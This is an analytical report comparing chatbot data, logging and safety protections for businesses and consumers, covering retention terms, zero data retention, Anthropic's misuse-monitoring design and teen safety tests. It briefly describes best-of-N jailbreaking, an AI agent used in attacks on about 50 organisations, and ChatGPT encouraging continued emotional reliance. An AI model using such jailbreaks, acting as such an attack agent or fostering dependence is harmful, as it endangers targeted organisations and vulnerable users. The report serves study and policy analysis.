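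Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a third case, in Microsoft's tool for building agents. For at least four weeks in August and September 2025, the audit log omitted four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as recorded. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off the record of its conversations and published the changed agent without leaving an entry in the log. Microsoft fixed the logging by early October. Datadog later found that two of the four events were again missing some or all of the time, and in March 2026 Microsoft said it could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells software that monitors such logs, so it has a commercial interest here, but it published the steps of its test and Microsoft had confirmed the original fault.

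Logging failures are hard for a customer to notice, because a missing entry looks the same as an action that never happened. Both Korman and Datadog found theirs by performing an action and then searching the log for it. Any business can run the same test and repeat it after updates, since the Copilot Studio gap came back after a successful fix. All three failures involved Microsoft, but that doesn't show its competitors' logs are more reliable, because researchers may have examined Microsoft's more closely.

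### Controls left off, and personal accounts

There are few reliable independent figures on how many organisations turn these controls on. Security vendors publish surveys, but many draw on the vendors' own customers, and the vendors sell these controls, so the results are weak evidence about businesses in general. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google could provide better evidence by publishing the share of eligible organisations that use the feature to block data, not just the number that have access to it.

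The default settings suggest a large gap between the protection these controls can provide and the protection businesses actually get. Inference hooks do nothing until an owner connects a server and turns on enforcement. Microsoft supplies a ready-made DLP policy for Copilot prompts, but it starts in simulation mode, which logs sensitive prompts without blocking them. Google's *Create data protection rules* lists the feature as available only in certain editions of Workspace, with a paid add-on required for DLP in the Chrome browser. A gradual start is sensible because a badly written rule can stop legitimate work across a company, but a company that never finishes the trial will log its leaks without preventing them.

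Personal accounts are a larger gap, because none of the controls in a company's Claude or ChatGPT plan apply to them. Single sign-on doesn't cover them, their chats don't appear in the company's log, and an employee who leaves keeps everything in them. There is also no good independent evidence on how much work employees do through personal accounts. The surveys have the same weakness as those on DLP, and employees may be reluctant to admit to something their employer forbids.

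Strict controls can make this problem worse. If Claude refuses the insurance employee's records, the employee may paste them into a personal chatbot account. The company's log would then show a successful denial, even though the records had gone somewhere the company couldn't inspect. A fall in denials after a few months could mean that employees had learned the policy or that they had switched to other tools. DLP software in the browser or on the company's network may catch some of this, but not if the employee retypes the data on a personal phone. Levi recommends telling employees how to fix a blocked prompt, for example by removing the account numbers. They can then finish the job with the approved tool.

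### Whom the controls protect

These controls mainly serve the employer, which buys them, writes the rules and reads the results. They also protect the customers whose records employees handle. Some also let the business check on its provider. For example, Anthropic's list of recorded events includes access to customer data by Anthropic staff, although the entries don't name the individual.

Employees benefit less than the business does, and they lose some privacy. Someone who uses a work account to ask about a medical condition or a dispute with a manager should assume that the employer can read the conversation. Anthropic lists archiving as a use for inference hooks, in which a server copies every conversation and always replies "allow". The employee would see nothing unusual, and deleting the chat would not delete the employer's copy. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms of service,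 reads OpenAI's terms as making the employer responsible for getting any consent that administrators need to view employees' content. An employee's privacy therefore depends heavily on the employer's policies and local employment law.

Logs can also mislead an employer about what an employee did. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* says that an entry for a "viewed" chat means only that an app loaded it, perhaps in the background. Some of Anthropic's automatic processes can also appear under an employee's name. A manager who relied on these entries alone could accuse the wrong person, though an accurate log could also clear someone of a false accusation.

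The three controls do little about harm from the conversation itself. A company could program its server to look for signs that an employee is in crisis, but that would mean reporting the employee's state of mind to the employer.

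## Is a consumer's data less protected than a business's?

An employer can read what its staff type into a chatbot, but it can also negotiate what the provider does with the text. Someone with a personal account has no employer reading their conversations, but accepts the provider's standard terms. Those terms give the provider more freedom to train on the conversations and, in some cases, to keep them longer or use them to choose advertisements.

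### The terms, plan by plan

OpenAI uses conversations on its Free, Plus and Pro plans to improve its models unless the user switches off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. On its business plans and the API, it doesn't train on conversations by default.

Anthropic used to treat consumers' and businesses' data alike. As late as July 2025, its *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai* promised not to train on personal chats by default, apart from chats that users rated or that came up for safety review. Anthropic changed this policy at the end of August. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presented the change as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair,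 because existing users had to choose by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude, but Anthropic may train on the chats of anyone who leaves the training setting on. The change didn't apply to customers on commercial terms.

The table compares the main terms in early December 2026. For Google, it covers only the consumer version of Gemini, using Christakis's description from earlier in the year in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*.

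| | Consumer plans | Business plans | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google: yes, unless the user opts out | OpenAI, Anthropic: not by default | OpenAI, Anthropic: not by default |
| Effect of opting out | OpenAI: chat history stays. Google: Gemini generally stops saving chats | No need to opt out | No need to opt out |
| Normal retention | OpenAI, Anthropic: until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | OpenAI, Anthropic: until the user or the organisation's policy deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | OpenAI, Anthropic: usually up to 30 days, or none under zero data retention |
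| Longer retention | Anthropic: up to 5 years if the user allows training, up to 2 years if flagged. Google: up to 3 years after human review | Anthropic: up to 2 years if flagged | Anthropic: up to 2 years if flagged |
| Human review | Possible at all three | Anthropic: possible for flagged chats | Anthropic: possible for flagged chats. OpenAI: none under zero data retention, except for suspected child abuse images |
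| Advertising | OpenAI: on Free and Go accounts in the US. Anthropic, Google: none | Not part of OpenAI's test | Not part of OpenAI's test |
| Who controls deletion | The user | The user and the organisation | The developer's organisation, within the provider's limits |

The consumer opt-outs have exceptions. If a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even though the user has opted out. It may also use sessions in Daybreak, one of its trusted access programmes, when someone joins through a personal account. OpenAI's reason is that these sessions help it strengthen its safeguards against hacking. Anthropic can use flagged chats to train the models its safety team relies on, whatever the user has chosen, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

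Anthropic's five-year retention period is less of a concern than it sounds for users who delete their chats. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that the training copies are de-identified and that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training. But deletion can't remove a chat from a training run in progress or from a model already trained on it.

Businesses get no better terms than consumers for flagged chats. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer's conversation as a violation of its rules, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same periods for commercial customers.

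A consumer can have more control than an employee over deleting their data. Someone with a personal ChatGPT account can export their data or delete the account from the settings menu. In most managed workspaces, an employee has to ask the owner, and on ChatGPT Enterprise administrators decide how long the company keeps chats. Consumers can still leave data behind by accident. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* warns that a file saved to ChatGPT's Library stays there after the user deletes the chat it came from.

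### Two studies of the consumer terms

In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University read 28 documents from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The documents included privacy policies, the sub-policies they linked to, and help pages users could reach from the chat window. According to Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*, the researchers borrowed their method from California's consumer privacy law, which all six companies must follow. They checked whether each company trained on chats, what personal data it collected for that purpose, and what choice it gave users.

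All six developers trained on chats by default. Some kept the data indefinitely, some let people read transcripts, and only some committed to removing identifying details first. Companies with several products, such as Google and Meta, routinely combined chats with searches, purchases or social media activity. Most developers took no steps to keep children's conversations out of training. Microsoft collected data from under-18s but said it did not build language models with it.

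King gives an example of where this could lead. Someone asks for heart-friendly recipes, the company infers a health problem, the person starts seeing ads for medication, and the inference eventually reaches an insurer. She presents this as a realistic scenario, not a case the researchers found.

The 2026 study is by Théodore Christakis, who holds a chair in AI law and regulation at the University of Grenoble Alpes, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals published his summary. He compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The interfaces matter because a right to opt out is less useful if the setting is hard to find or using it has an unexpected drawback. In Gemini, for example, users who turn off the activity setting generally lose the ability to resume old chats, so some will leave it on despite preferring not to share their conversations.

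Christakis also found that all five companies reserve the right to have people read consumer chats for safety, quality or support. Only Gemini displays a prominent warning not to enter anything the user wouldn't want a reviewer to read. All five promise in some form not to sell user data, but that promise doesn't cover the cloud hosts, review contractors and other suppliers that may handle chats for them. Contracts and laws such as Europe's GDPR normally restrict what these suppliers can do with the data, but Christakis complains that users can't tell who the suppliers are.

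Part of King's scenario has since become more concrete. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements on its Free and Go plans in the United States. The ads are personalised by default, using past chats and stored memories if the user has memory turned on. This is still far from an insurer learning about somebody's heart.

Christakis also asked each chatbot about the risk that unpublished academic ideas might leak to other users. All five called the risk very low but recommended precautions, such as using a code name for the idea. He finds this telling, but it is his weakest evidence, because a chatbot has no special information about how its maker handles data.

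Both studies rely on what companies publish about themselves. They show what the companies allow themselves to do, but a company may reserve broad rights and use few of them. The studies don't show how many chats employees read, how often a model repeats something private, or whether a company breaks its own rules.

### A court order that divided ChatGPT's customers

In 2025, in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most API customers, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement.

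OpenAI is a party to the case, so its claim that the plaintiffs' demand is baseless deserves some caution. But it had little reason to invent a list that included many of its own paying customers.

The order covered some businesses as well as consumers. It applied to the Team plan, which was for businesses, and to the API, where most developers are businesses. A small firm on the Team plan therefore had the same exposure as a student on the free plan.

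Customers were exempt from the preservation order for two different reasons. Under ZDR, OpenAI had never stored the chats, so it had nothing to preserve. It did store Enterprise chats, but the court made clear at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded them. A judge in another case could decide to include them. A court order overrides a deletion promise on any plan, but it can't make a company hand over data it doesn't have.

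OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI said it would keep a limited set of data from April to September, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Only a small legal and security team could open the data, and OpenAI said at the time that it would not give it to the newspaper or the court. The known harm was therefore limited, but someone who deleted a chat in May 2025 and expected it to be gone by the end of June was wrong, and no setting on a personal account would have stopped OpenAI from keeping it.

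### What zero data retention covers

ZDR is the strongest of these protections, but many business users don't have it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* limits standard ZDR to the API and to Claude Code when a business uses it with an API key. It excludes the Claude app on Team and Enterprise plans, so a bank employee who chats with Claude in a browser does not normally have ZDR. Claude Code on the Enterprise plan has a separate version, but a company can't turn it on itself because Anthropic has to approve the account first, according to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*.

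A developer with zero data retention can also lose some of this protection without noticing, just by adding one tool to an agent. Anthropic keeps data from batch jobs for 29 days and from its code execution tool for up to 30, and the API usually doesn't block these developers from using either feature.

Even under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged text for up to two years. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* sensibly recommends that buyers ask separately about logs, metadata and safety signals.

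### Why monitoring needs stored data

Deleting everything immediately can make misuse harder to detect, because some of it is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work.

Longer operations are harder still to catch one request at a time. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent targeted about 50 organisations, delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. The person behind such an attack may also be using a customer's stolen account, in which case the customer has as much interest as Anthropic in detecting the pattern.

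That is why Anthropic has required 30-day retention for Fable and Mythos since the June launch. The rule changed things only for organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their chats on every model.

Anthropic assured the affected businesses that it would not train new Claude models on the data and would delete nearly all of it after 30 days. It said that, by default, no employee could read the data. A small group of approved reviewers could open flagged material, and a log that they could not alter would record every access.

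Many regulated companies found this insufficient. If Anthropic stores a bank's conversations, the bank may have to notify its customers and rewrite contracts. Strict rules also limit who may see some of the material, such as privileged legal advice or reports on drug safety, and a reviewer at Anthropic would not normally qualify.

OpenAI took advantage of the dispute. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) noted that some recent models had come with retention requirements and promised to keep offering zero data retention. It also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, in which automated checks look for patterns across requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI's staff would learn the type and severity of a suspected problem but would not see the text.

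Thirteen days later Anthropic announced its own answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* credits talks with more than 100 customers, which must have begun well before OpenAI's announcement, though competition may have sped up the work.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

With all its options turned on, EFS works in this order:

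1. The business sends a request to Claude, and the usual real-time classifiers check it.
2. A record of the exchange goes into the business's own cloud storage, encrypted with keys that the business controls.
3. Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud provider's on some platforms, analyse a rolling window of these records. They look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to build cyberweapons, and for stolen passwords.
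4. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers.
5. The business's security staff pick up the case and look into it, using the records they hold.

Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations, and that nobody uses them to train models or classifiers. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but the customer pays for storage.

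CX Today's headline about Anthropic dropping its retention requirement is therefore only half right. The records still exist, but the bank holds them instead of Anthropic. A court could presumably order the bank to preserve them, as one did with OpenAI, but the bank would receive the order itself and could contest it.

EFS is well suited to stolen accounts and to agents that exceed their instructions, because in both cases the customer wants to know. It is less convincing when the customer is responsible for the misuse. If somebody senior in a company were using Claude for an attack, the warning might go to their own colleagues. OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI receives its own signal and can act on it. Anthropic seems to protect against this risk mainly by choosing who can join and by using real-time classifiers.

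The product entered public beta in late November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Eligible organisations can use it on Anthropic's developer platform and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft's Foundry to follow. Organisations have to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that applying does not guarantee access.

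To cover the gap, Anthropic has let eligible customers use Fable with ordinary ZDR for their own internal applications, according to its *Covered Models*. Real-time classifiers still run on this traffic, but Anthropic can't search it for patterns over several weeks. It evidently considers that risk tolerable for a while with organisations it knows. That makes sense, but it means the 30-day rule was less absolute than it first appeared.

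### Could consumers have something similar?

Individuals currently have no equivalent. Anthropic excludes all its personal plans, including paid ones, from ZDR, and it designed EFS for organisations. OpenAI's closest option for individuals is a temporary chat, which doesn't appear in the user's history and isn't used for training, though OpenAI may keep it for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Claude's incognito chats aren't used for training either.

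Bargaining power explains much of the difference. Eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and other large banks spent months working with Anthropic on the design, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic also talked with a quarter of the Fortune 100. These buyers could have refused to use Fable, which would have cost Anthropic a great deal of money.

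A provider loses almost no money when a single subscriber leaves, and that subscriber has few better options, since every large provider in both studies trains on consumer chats by default. Consumers have some influence as a group. Anthropic spent $8 million on a Super Bowl campaign about keeping Claude free of advertisements, presumably because it thought people cared. But a company can advertise one popular promise without changing the rest of its terms.

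One argument for protecting business data more than consumer data is that banks, hospitals and law firms have legal duties to protect other people's information, so they need terms that let them comply. This is a good reason to protect business data but a weaker one for protecting consumer data less, because a patient's symptoms are just as private when the patient types them into a personal account as when a hospital enters them under a business contract.

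Safety is a stronger justification. Anyone can open a personal account, whereas a provider can check a company before giving it ZDR. A company also has a security team to receive a warning. If Anthropic sent the account holder a Safety Case about a lone attacker, it would alert the attacker. When a conversation puts the user at risk, some memory of earlier chats may also help. OpenAI's safety features can use limited context in rare, high-risk situations even if the user has turned memory off.

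That argument supports automated monitoring and a period of storage, but not advertising, and it only weakly supports training general models on consumer chats by default. When Anthropic imposed the 30-day rule on businesses, it kept safety monitoring separate from training on their data, so it could presumably do the same for consumers.

Payment doesn't explain the difference either. ChatGPT Plus and Claude Max subscribers pay, but they get the same training default as free users, who could reasonably be said to exchange their data for access. ChatGPT Go subscribers also pay and still get advertisements.

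Companies also argue that consumer conversations make models more useful and better at detecting scams. This is probably true, and users can opt out. But a default mostly affects people who never think about it. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, and such a user's failure to opt out is poor evidence of consent. Asking people to opt in would produce less data, but it would come from people who had at least considered the question.

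Christakis proposes a middle course called Sealed Mode, a separate section of the app for sensitive subjects such as health. The provider would not use these chats for advertising or, apart from narrow safety exceptions announced in advance, for training. It would delete them quickly by default, and staff could open them only under set criteria that an auditor could check. Unlike a temporary chat, the mode could carry a user's medical history from one conversation to the next, without sharing it with the rest of the product.

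Existing technology makes this plausible. Apple's Private Cloud Compute processes requests on servers built so that Apple cannot store or read those requests, and Meta has designed a similar system for WhatsApp. Detecting misuse over many sessions is the difficult part, because an attacker could choose the sealed section. One version of OpenAI's planned system suggests a possible answer. It would keep conversations on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds, while an automated monitor reported the type and severity of any problem. An individual could use this without a security team or a cloud account, and OpenAI could suspend a suspicious account without reading its chats. An innocent user could then decide whether to share the conversation in an appeal.

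So far OpenAI has offered this only to business customers. Extending it to hundreds of millions of people would cost money, and anyone who lost their key might also lose their history. Someone independent would also need to check Sealed Mode, since users can't tell from the chat window whether a provider is keeping its promises.

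## Are consumers less protected overall?

Weaker data terms don't prove that consumers are less protected overall. That broader claim could mean that consumers have fewer controls than businesses, get them later, or suffer more harm. Each version needs different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

Consumer and enterprise plans include different controls, and which has fewer depends on how one counts. Consumers can't get an audit log, a DLP check or an administrator who blocks risky actions, but some consumer apps have age prediction and alerts for parents, which an employer has little use for.

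Testing whether consumers get safety controls later than enterprises requires release dates for every control that eventually reached both groups. Lockdown Mode came to personal accounts almost four months after it came to enterprise plans, but OpenAI built age prediction for consumers from the start. A list limited to controls that began on enterprise plans would always show consumers getting them later.

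Harm is the hardest to compare, because comparing it would require counts of similar injuries and losses per user on each kind of plan, which the large providers don't publish. Lawsuits are a poor substitute because they contain one side's allegations and leave out everyone who didn't sue. A business that loses data may also prefer to settle quietly, so harm to consumers may simply be more visible.

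### Distress and self-harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT reportedly had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, so the same rate would mean about 1.5 million people a week. This figure counts people in danger and doesn't measure how many ChatGPT has harmed. Some may be better off for the conversation.

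In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had retrained its default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. It had also changed the product around the model: it moved sensitive conversations to safer models, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take a break. OpenAI estimates that the rate of answers about suicide and self-harm that didn't meet its guidelines fell by 65%. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of good answers rose from 77% to 91%, so bad answers fell by about 61%. Because that test scored the model rather than the product around it, the similar drop suggests that training produced most of the improvement.

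Both figures measure answers against OpenAI's own guidelines and don't show whether fewer people came to harm. The clinicians who rated the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

These changes followed a lawsuit filed on 26 August 2025 by the Raine family, whose teenage son had died by suicide. The family sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. The complaint alleged that OpenAI already had a control outside the model that blocked users seeking copyrighted material, but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

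OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards the same day. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that a week later the company set out a 120-day plan, which included sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. The lawsuit probably sped up this work, but OpenAI had almost certainly planned some of it already.

On Claude.ai, a classifier looks for signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and triggers a banner with local helplines. Claude may also offer a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for coping with such thoughts, according to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*. The banner doesn't depend on the model's answer, so it can still help someone when that answer is poor.

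In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% on the single messages and 56% on the longer conversations. A test of single messages would have missed most of the difference between the two models, which matters because people in distress often talk for a long time.

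Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that rates technology for families, worked with a Stanford mental health laboratory to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots had improved at responding to explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other conditions that affect young people. According to Education Week (2025), two of the companies objected that the test ignored their platforms' protective features. Common Sense Media later tested some of those features directly. In a March 2026 assessment, it found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or changed the subject.

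### Age checks

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on its consumer plans in January 2026 (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*). The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as what they discuss, when they use ChatGPT and how old the account is. If it predicts that the user is a minor, OpenAI moves the account to a version with more protections. An adult can move back by sending a selfie or government ID to the verification company Persona, which deletes the images within seven days (OpenAI, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*).

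The system can mistake a teenager for an adult and remove the extra protections, or mistake an adult for a teenager, who must then accept restrictions or provide a selfie or ID. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, but gives no error rate.

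The 12% figure may be out of date, but a later test was not reassuring. In Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers posed as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, talked about middle school and puberty, and stated that they were 13. None of the accounts moved to the teen version. A few accounts over one week can't establish an error rate, and OpenAI's system may need more time. But ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that the user was 13, so the control outside the model didn't act on information the model already had.

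Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or over, so it doesn't need a teen version. Users only have to confirm their age when they sign up. If someone later mentions being under 18, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors. A 15-year-old who never mentions their age may go unnoticed, although Anthropic said in December 2025 that it was developing a classifier to detect subtler signs.

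### Parental controls and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raine lawsuit. Parents who link their account to their child's can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT won't open, and turn off features such as voice, memory and image generation. Teenagers can unlink their accounts, but ChatGPT notifies the parents, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. Parents can't read the chats, but OpenAI alerts them in a few high-risk situations, such as talk of suicide.

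On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which added more protections and study tools. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised "stronger built-in safety protections", including alerts about eating disorders. Common Sense Media describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model, so the launch was a rare chance to see what controls outside the model add. Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT in the weeks before and ran the same prompts again afterwards, more than 4,000 in total.

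Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, ChatGPT's answers to those prompts changed as follows:

| Share of answers that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Gave any resource (hotline, named type of professional or general medical help) | 77% | 74% |
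| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a hotline, suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 77% |
| Named a hotline, depression prompts only | 63% | 3% |
| Named a hotline, substance use prompts only | 4% | 58% |

The reviewers judged much of the advice clinically sound, and ChatGPT refused, for example, to help a teenager hide an eating disorder from a parent. Still, the new version didn't make crisis answers clearly safer. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the test can't show whether the new settings caused hotline referrals to decline.

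The alerts did worse. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parents and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, lasting from under five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That explains some of the failures, but some of the accounts had been linked for longer.

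Accounts that testers used for weeks produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. The two after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on those topics. Four alerts is a small number for hundreds of alarming prompts, though a parent doesn't need one for each. The three-day delay is more serious, because a suicidal crisis can pass or end in death long before then.

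Quiet Hours worked better because it is a fixed control. It shut the app completely, and testers got around it only by changing the device's time zone. Study Hours, which starts a teenager's chats in a tutoring mode, was much weaker. Testers bypassed it by deleting "@study" from the message box, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment.

### Companion chatbots

On Character.AI, people chat with invented characters, often for companionship. Several families sued the company over their children's suicides and mental health crises. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and gradually lowered the limit. To enforce the ban, it combined its own model for estimating users' ages with outside services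 such as Persona, according to Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25*.

A ban on open-ended chat is the strictest of these consumer protections because it doesn't depend on how a character answers, though it still relies on the age check. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said that teenagers who lost their chatbots might harm themselves, and asked the state to issue a public warning. There seems to be no public data on whether the ban reduced harm or sent teenagers to other companion apps.

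In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*), including one brought by Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). A settlement gives a family some resolution, but it does not establish whether the chatbot caused the harm.

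General chatbots can become companions too. OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid romantic language and anything that encourages emotional dependence. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, both before and after the August launch. But most of its friendly conversation hardly changed. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied in both rounds of testing, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch.

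Such conversations are hard for a filter to catch. Charbel Habib, a father suing OpenAI, blames ChatGPT's discussions of philosophy for the death of his 15-year-old son. He told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If his account is right, a classifier that looked for dangerous subjects might have found nothing to block in those passages.

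A California court coordinated twelve lawsuits over ChatGPT in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), and there were 33 by 1 December (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). These cases are enough to show a serious complaint, but not how common the harm is among a billion users.

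### Chatbots built on somebody else's model

Suppose a small tutoring company builds a homework helper on the API, and a 15-year-old tells it that she wants to hurt herself. The model's training still applies, so it will probably answer with care and suggest that she talk to someone. But the crisis banner is part of Claude.ai and the parental alerts are part of ChatGPT, so she has neither unless the tutoring company has built its own versions. She also has no enterprise administrator to restrict the chatbot or read its logs.

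Anthropic ran its December 2025 tests without a system prompt, so the scores give some idea of what such a company starts with. In the longer conversations, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time, and the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 did so 78% of the time. The company might do better by writing a good system prompt, or worse by choosing an old model to save money, and the student can't tell which it has done.

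Specialised apps vary widely in how well they protect users, whether or not they run on a large provider's model. A small company can build better protections than OpenAI for a narrow group of users. In Common Sense Media's tests, some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure, a much better response than ChatGPT's. But Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* rated the popular therapy app Wysa an "unacceptable" risk, partly because it had no human oversight. Two other apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the tests without warning users or referring them elsewhere.

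### Contracts

In late 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the models' output. Their standard consumer terms didn't include that promise. This protection is valuable to a publisher or a software company, but it is unrelated to the injuries in the lawsuits above.

The limits on liability look similar for consumers and businesses. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Its standard business terms also set the cap at 12 months of fees. Under those caps, a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, while a company paying $2 million a year could recover up to $2 million. Large customers such as banks can also negotiate a higher cap, but small developers on standard terms, like consumers, can't.

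Big customers can buy support with guaranteed response times, which matters if an agent is deleting files. Under Europe's GDPR, a provider that handles personal data on a business customer's behalf must also let that customer audit it, although many customers accept an outside auditor's report instead. Individuals can ask for a copy of their data or complain to a regulator, but they have no right to inspect the provider's systems.

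Consumers have one advantage over businesses: public officials sometimes sue for them, while a business usually has to enforce a broken contractual promise at its own expense. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate lawsuits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent.

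### The precedent of Microsoft's security logs

In May 2023 hackers linked to China began reading email belonging to US government departments and other Microsoft customers. The State Department noticed in June because it paid for a premium licence that logged access to individual messages. Customers on cheaper licences didn't have those logs, so they could not have found the intrusion this way.

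US officials and security experts criticised Microsoft for charging extra for records that contained evidence of a break-in. In July 2023, Microsoft announced that it would add these records to its standard licence at no extra cost and keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90. Federal agencies on the standard licence began receiving the added records in February 2024.

The case shows that a company can move a protection into its basic product after selling it as an extra. The feature already existed, so most of the remaining cost was storage and rollout. But only organisations gained. The hackers also got into some personal accounts, whose owners received no comparable log.

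A log also helps only if somebody reads it. The State Department's security staff had written their own alert for unusual access, but few households have anything like that. The best candidates for consumer plans are therefore controls that work without staff. Lockdown Mode is one, and another would be an automatic warning when an agent does something unusual, like the text a bank sends about a strange payment.

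The same reasoning applies to chatbots built on the API. Anthropic could offer developers its crisis classifier and helpline banner as a ready-made component that is on by default. The tutoring company could then protect its students without hiring a mental health expert.

### Is the difference justified?

Businesses need more control over data than consumers do because they hold other people's records, whereas a consumer mostly risks their own. They also employ people who can maintain a data loss prevention (DLP) server and investigate its alerts. Giving the same server settings to a consumer without those skills would add little protection and could lead to mistakes.

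Consumers can't negotiate terms, and they are more likely than employees to use a chatbot alone, at night or at a bad moment in their lives. They may also be children. A colleague may catch poor advice that an employee gets at work, but someone at home asking about debt or a new symptom may act on the answer straight away.

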